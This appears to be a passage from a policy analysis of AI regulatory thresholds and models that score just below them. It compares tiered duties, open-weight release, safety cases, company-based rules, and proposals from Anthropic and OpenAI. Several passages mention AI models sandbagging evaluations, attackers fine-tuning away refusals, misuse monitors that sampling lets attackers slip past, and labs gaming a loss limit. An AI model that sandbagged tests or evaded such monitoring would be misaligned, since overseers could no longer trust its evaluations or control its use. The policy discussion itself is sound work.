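Kaplow's reasoning favors a clear line for start-ups, since there are many of them and few can afford long arguments with a regulator. It supports a clear line less strongly for the largest developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above the EU threshold at the end of 2024, and with so few cases, all of them different, a regulator can judge each one individually.

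A test score also gives developers much less certainty than a compute count. A model whose true score is 80, right at the cutoff, has about an even chance of landing on either side, and its developer can't know which until the test is over. The test gives a clear result, but for this model the result depends on chance. If the developer knew nothing else about the hosted model, a score of 79 would leave a 40% chance that its true score was at or above the cutoff.

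When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves out any model just below its compute threshold.

### The full duties of the level above

A 40% chance of danger is four times the 10% limit in the earlier example of the expected-cost rule, so the hosted model would get every safeguard. Companies have made this choice several times and could afford it. METR's template for developers behind the leaders makes applying the safeguards the default. A developer must apply them, or halt development and deployment until it can, unless it has reasonably strong evidence that its model lacks a hazardous capability. It must also halt if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation.

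One objection is that 60% of the hosted models with this score would be harmless, so their users would face extra refusals with no safety benefit. That burden is tolerable when the developer already has the safeguards. OpenAI could give GPT-6 Sol protections it had designed for earlier models, so covering one more model probably cost it little. The start-up would have to build its safeguards from scratch. At the hypothetical $5 million, they would raise the cost of the training run by almost half, for a model that nobody has any particular reason to think dangerous.

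Full duties amount to a ban on the open-weight model. Users can remove its refusals, and filters that run on the developer's servers don't protect copies on other people's computers. At the highest capability levels, full duties could also amount to a ban on hosted models, because nobody yet knows how to build some of the safeguards.

### An intermediate tier

Some safeguards prevent much more harm per dollar than others, which a single 10% limit for the whole package doesn't reflect. Suppose that of the $5 million in the earlier example, the first $1 million would prevent $42 million of expected harm from a model above the threshold, and the other $4 million would prevent only $8 million more. The cheap measures are worth adding once the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1/42, or 2.4%, while the expensive ones are worth adding only if that chance is at least 50%. On the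 100-question test, models that score from 72 to 79 would get only the cheap measures.

Seven duties are obvious candidates for such a tier.

Notifying an authority that a model is close to a threshold takes a few days of staff time. Notification is most useful for models that developers deliberately keep below a compute threshold, and for efficient models that are as capable as larger ones. The European Commission can designate such models but currently has to find them itself. A start-up would only have to send in the compute estimate and assumptions that EU guidelines already expect it to document. Reading the notices would be a greater burden for the Commission, because its evaluation unit is small.

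Disclosing the margin means reporting the score, the cutoff and the standard error together, for example a score of 79 against a cutoff of 80, with a standard error of 4.1. This takes almost no effort and helps with measurement error, because readers can see that the score is weak evidence of which side of the cutoff the model is on. METR's template also has developers publish two numbers. The first is an "early warning threshold", below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the hazardous capability. The second is the score the developer would expect from a model that has the capability. Any model that scores between the two is a near miss, which gives the term a clear definition. But publishing the exact figure for an open-weight model could help attackers choose which model to retrain, so a regulator might accept the figure in confidence.

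A re-test on a date fixed at release catches models that become more capable as people find better ways to use them. It also reduces chance error. Averaging two tests with different questions would cut the hosted model's standard error from 4.1 points to 2.9. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI spent on its long hacking tests, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 in computation, and skilled testers would cost far more. METR's template adds a conversation with an outside auditor every three to six months, in which the developer forecasts when its models will cross the threshold.

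Protecting the weights is the most expensive of the seven duties. It matters when weak elicitation has wrongly placed a model below the threshold, because a thief could remove the refusals and fine-tune the model as much as they liked. Under METR's template, a model that can help with chemical or biological weapons should have security against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and one that can automate AI research should have security against the best state hackers. Developers could reasonably protect a model just below a threshold against criminals only. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this duty makes sense only until the publication date.

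Under staged access, the developer gives the model to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. The developer loses revenue in the meantime, and people without the right connections have to wait, but the first users may find abilities that testers missed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing smaller versions from February and the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

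Monitoring for misuse can take much less computation than the system OpenAI built for Astra, which adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. Suppose an attacker needs 30 conversations with the hosted model. If the developer checks a random tenth of all conversations, and its classifier flags half the dangerous ones it checks, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Sampling can't block the first dangerous answer, and an attacker who needs only two or three answers will probably go undetected. It suits a model that is probably harmless, and it would give early warning if the capability test had been wrong, though users still lose some privacy.

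A duty to report incidents requires little work from developers until an incident occurs. California gives developers of models above its threshold 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and developers of models below it could use the same form. Reports reveal false negatives from any cause, including sandbagging, but usually only after some damage has occurred. They would be more useful if they also covered attacks that the developer blocked.

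The last two duties hardly work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't see what people do with it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, users and inference providers (the companies that host and run AI models) to secure the systems they control. This suggests a partial remedy, since a company that rents out access to someone else's open-weight model could monitor and report too. The duties still wouldn't cover anyone with enough hardware to run a private copy.

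Some safeguards work poorly when they are only partly funded. A thief needs only one way in, so half of a security budget may stop far fewer than half of the thieves. An intermediate tier should therefore require cheap measures in full and leave expensive ones for models above the threshold.

METR wrote its template for companies like the start-up. A model stays in the light category if its general benchmark scores are below those of the leading models of early 2024, if it does substantially worse than those models and human experts on cheap tests of biology, hacking and AI research, and if its developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, full evaluations begin. The date is only an example, but it shows how quickly such a cutoff goes out of date. At Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress, 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve about as much in late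 2026 as 16 times that amount did in early 2024, so the start-up's model would almost certainly fail the first condition. A developer could sensibly raise the cutoff for general benchmarks as the frontier moves, but it shouldn't raise the biology cutoff for that reason, since a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear.

### Why publishing the weights matters

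The hosted model and the open-weight model have the same score, so they have the same chance of being above the cutoff when tested. But the hosted model's developer can add safeguards later. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards does the same expected harm every month. If the developer re-tests the hosted model after three months and fixes the problem, the harm lasts three months. Published weights might remain dangerous for 24 months, until defenses improve. The open-weight model would then do eight times as much expected harm, so the 10% limit for the hosted model would become 1.25% for the open-weight model.

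The chance that the model is dangerous also changes, because the developer has to allow for whatever people later do with the weights. If fine-tuning and better tools eventually add 4 points, the open-weight model has a 77% chance of ending up above the cutoff.

Hosting a model isn't fully reversible either. Users keep the answers they have received, competitors may have trained their own models on those answers, and someone may have stolen the weights.

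The case for openness is strong, and some of it belongs in the same calculation. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to another company, and small countries can use one without depending on a few American or Chinese suppliers. Safety researchers need weights too, for example to try the noise test for sandbagging, which outsiders can't run on a model they can reach only through its developer's website. Withholding weights therefore causes a greater loss than adding a filter. If the loss is four times as large, the limit rises from 1.25% to 5%.

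Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should count only marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other models. They found too little research to establish that risk for most kinds of misuse. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, after finding that other open models had similar biology scores.

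This argument can change the result. If another developer is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding this one prevents at most six months of harm. Together with the greater losses from withholding, that raises the limit to 20%. A model that scored 70 would then pass easily, because it would have about a 10% chance of ending up above the cutoff even after gaining 4 points. The model that scored 79 would still fail by a wide margin.

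These inputs are invented, and a defender of openness could reasonably choose others. But they suggest a compromise for the model at 79. The developer could host the model for six months before releasing its weights, have a skilled team fine-tune it as an attacker would, and release the weights if it stayed below the cutoff. By then a competitor might have published something similar, which would weaken the case for waiting longer.

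### Do more tiers just create more near misses?

An intermediate tier has its own lower edge, and a model that scores 71 now narrowly misses it. Smaller jumps in duties make each mistake less harmful, which is the usual reply to this problem, but that doesn't show that the total harm from mistakes falls.

Suppose one model in ten is placed on the wrong side of a threshold, and each mistake either wastes $5 million or leaves out protection worth $5 million. The average loss is $500,000 per model. If the same duties are split evenly between two thresholds, there are twice as many mistakes but each loses only $2.5 million, so the average loss is still $500,000.

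Extra tiers help only if doubling the size of a mistake more than doubles the loss, which is often the case. An unexpected bill for $5 million could close a start-up that would have survived one for $2.5 million, and a dangerous model with some monitoring may be far safer than one with none. The totals below assume that doubling the size of a mistake quadruples the loss and that each threshold costs $100,000 per model to administer.

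| Lines | Loss from mistakes | Administration | Total per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| 3 | $167,000 | $300,000 | $467,000 |
| 4 | $125,000 | $400,000 | $525,000 |

Two lines, which create one intermediate tier, cost the least here. One line would be best if each cost $500,000 to administer, and five would be best if each cost $20,000. So the objection holds against any scheme in which each tier needs its own tests, experts and appeals. It is much weaker if the tier is defined by scores from 72 to 79 on a test the developer has to run anyway.

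### A safety argument for each model

Thresholds might be unnecessary if every developer had to explain why its model was safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for company policy and government regulation, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. At the UK's AISI, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that they can help show decision-makers that a system is safe.

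This approach suits a near miss because a one-point difference in score matters less. METR's template lists three possible grounds for a safety case: the model is unable to do the harm, other measures control it, or it is aligned and wouldn't try. With a score of 79, the developer of the hosted model couldn't rely on the first ground, so it would have to show that its filters and monitoring work. The open-weight developer has no filters to rely on, so it would have to show that its model is unable to do the harm even after determined fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. For the start-up, low scores on a few cheap tests might be enough.

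In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety arguments for frontier training runs, with guidelines covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behavior. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings complications that make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. The proposal still needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide which training runs count as frontier, and a start-up just outside that definition would owe no safety argument.

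In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with official approval. Because such judgments are hard to standardize, regulators might also favor some companies over others. Westover adds that reviews of individual releases may come too late and would miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

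Even a mature industry can get a safety case wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as a box-ticking exercise. An AI developer with a finished model that scored just under the cutoff would be similarly tempted to assume the model was safe and treat its safety case as a formality.

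Safety cases seem most useful for a small number of powerful models, with reviewers who can reject a case. In Kaplow's terms, they are a standard, and they would work poorly for hundreds of start-ups. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk describes a more practical version. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests and monitors them for internal use, and adds protection against misuse at public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. The safeguards increase with the number of people exposed to the model, so a model just below a threshold is reviewed again each time more people are about to use it.

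### Duties on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that do a great deal of frontier AI development, rather than individual models. A regulator could identify these companies by their annual spending on AI research and development. Their duties would cover how the company works as a whole, including its security and internal use of AI, and wouldn't depend on whether a particular model crossed a threshold.

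Company-wide duties remove most of the near-miss problem for a large company. Its model weights need protection whether the latest model scored 79 or 81, and it would gain nothing by shrinking one training run by 4%. These duties also cover models that never go on sale. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and Westover's worry about stolen research applies even to a company that hasn't yet built a dangerous model. His preferred stopgaps include limits on how much computation a company may use for AI research, which don't depend on any model's score.

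Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would probably exempt a start-up or an open-weight developer with low spending, however capable its model was. The approach rests on the assumption that the biggest spenders will usually reach dangerous abilities first. Efficient models weaken that assumption, and the approach offers no protection once other developers catch up. Some companies would also fall just below the spending threshold, and the evidence from banks suggests that some would stay small or split up to remain exempt.

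Duties based on the company and duties based on the model can cover each other's gaps. A large developer could have permanent duties on security, monitoring and incident reports, with extra safeguards for models above a capability threshold. A small developer could have no duties until a cheap test gave a worrying result. California already uses both a company trigger and a model trigger, but its heavier duties apply only when a company meets both. A law meant to cover near misses would impose some duties on a company that met either one.

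### Anthropic's ladder

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal in its safety roadmap of publishing concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that scale with risk. It described the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments. In June it published its Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as a roadmap that runs from transparency and independent evaluation up to government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

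A near-miss model would be on one of the lower rungs of such a ladder, where outsiders would at least evaluate it. How much the ladder protects depends on the distance to the top. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had prepared for Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

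The critics have a point about models just below the threshold. To block such a model, a government would have to forecast harm from a system that had not yet hurt anyone. Forecasts of AI risk are poor, and a developer could nearly always produce a lower estimate. The power to block would therefore matter mainly for models far above the threshold, and governments would have to rely mostly on weaker measures for models near it.

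Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader law on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human direction), and measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have a duty to accept the embedded evaluators, who could look into a score of 79 as easily as one of 81. Legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

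### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that all the leading laboratories adopt common thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI has also asked governments to set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop.

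OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is

perplexity = e^L

where L is the loss, the average of −ln(p) over many fragments of text, and p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. A laboratory can measure this on millions of fragments, so chance error would be tiny compared with the 4 points on a 100-question biology test. The laboratories would have to use the same text and allow for the different ways in which their models divide it up.

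Even with precise measurement, a model can fall just short of the limit. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a model trained with 4% less computation has a loss only about 0.6% higher, so two models on opposite sides of a limit could be almost identical. A limit on loss could also miss much of what makes a model dangerous. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share the same pretraining, but R1 scored twice as high on a difficult mathematics competition.

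The blogger Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits at all (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That is too harsh on the principle, since a common threshold would remove the excuse that competitors are less careful, but it is fair about the details. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested combining loss with other measurements. These would matter a great deal near a limit, because without them a laboratory could keep its promise by stopping pretraining just short of the limit, then make the model more capable through reinforcement learning.
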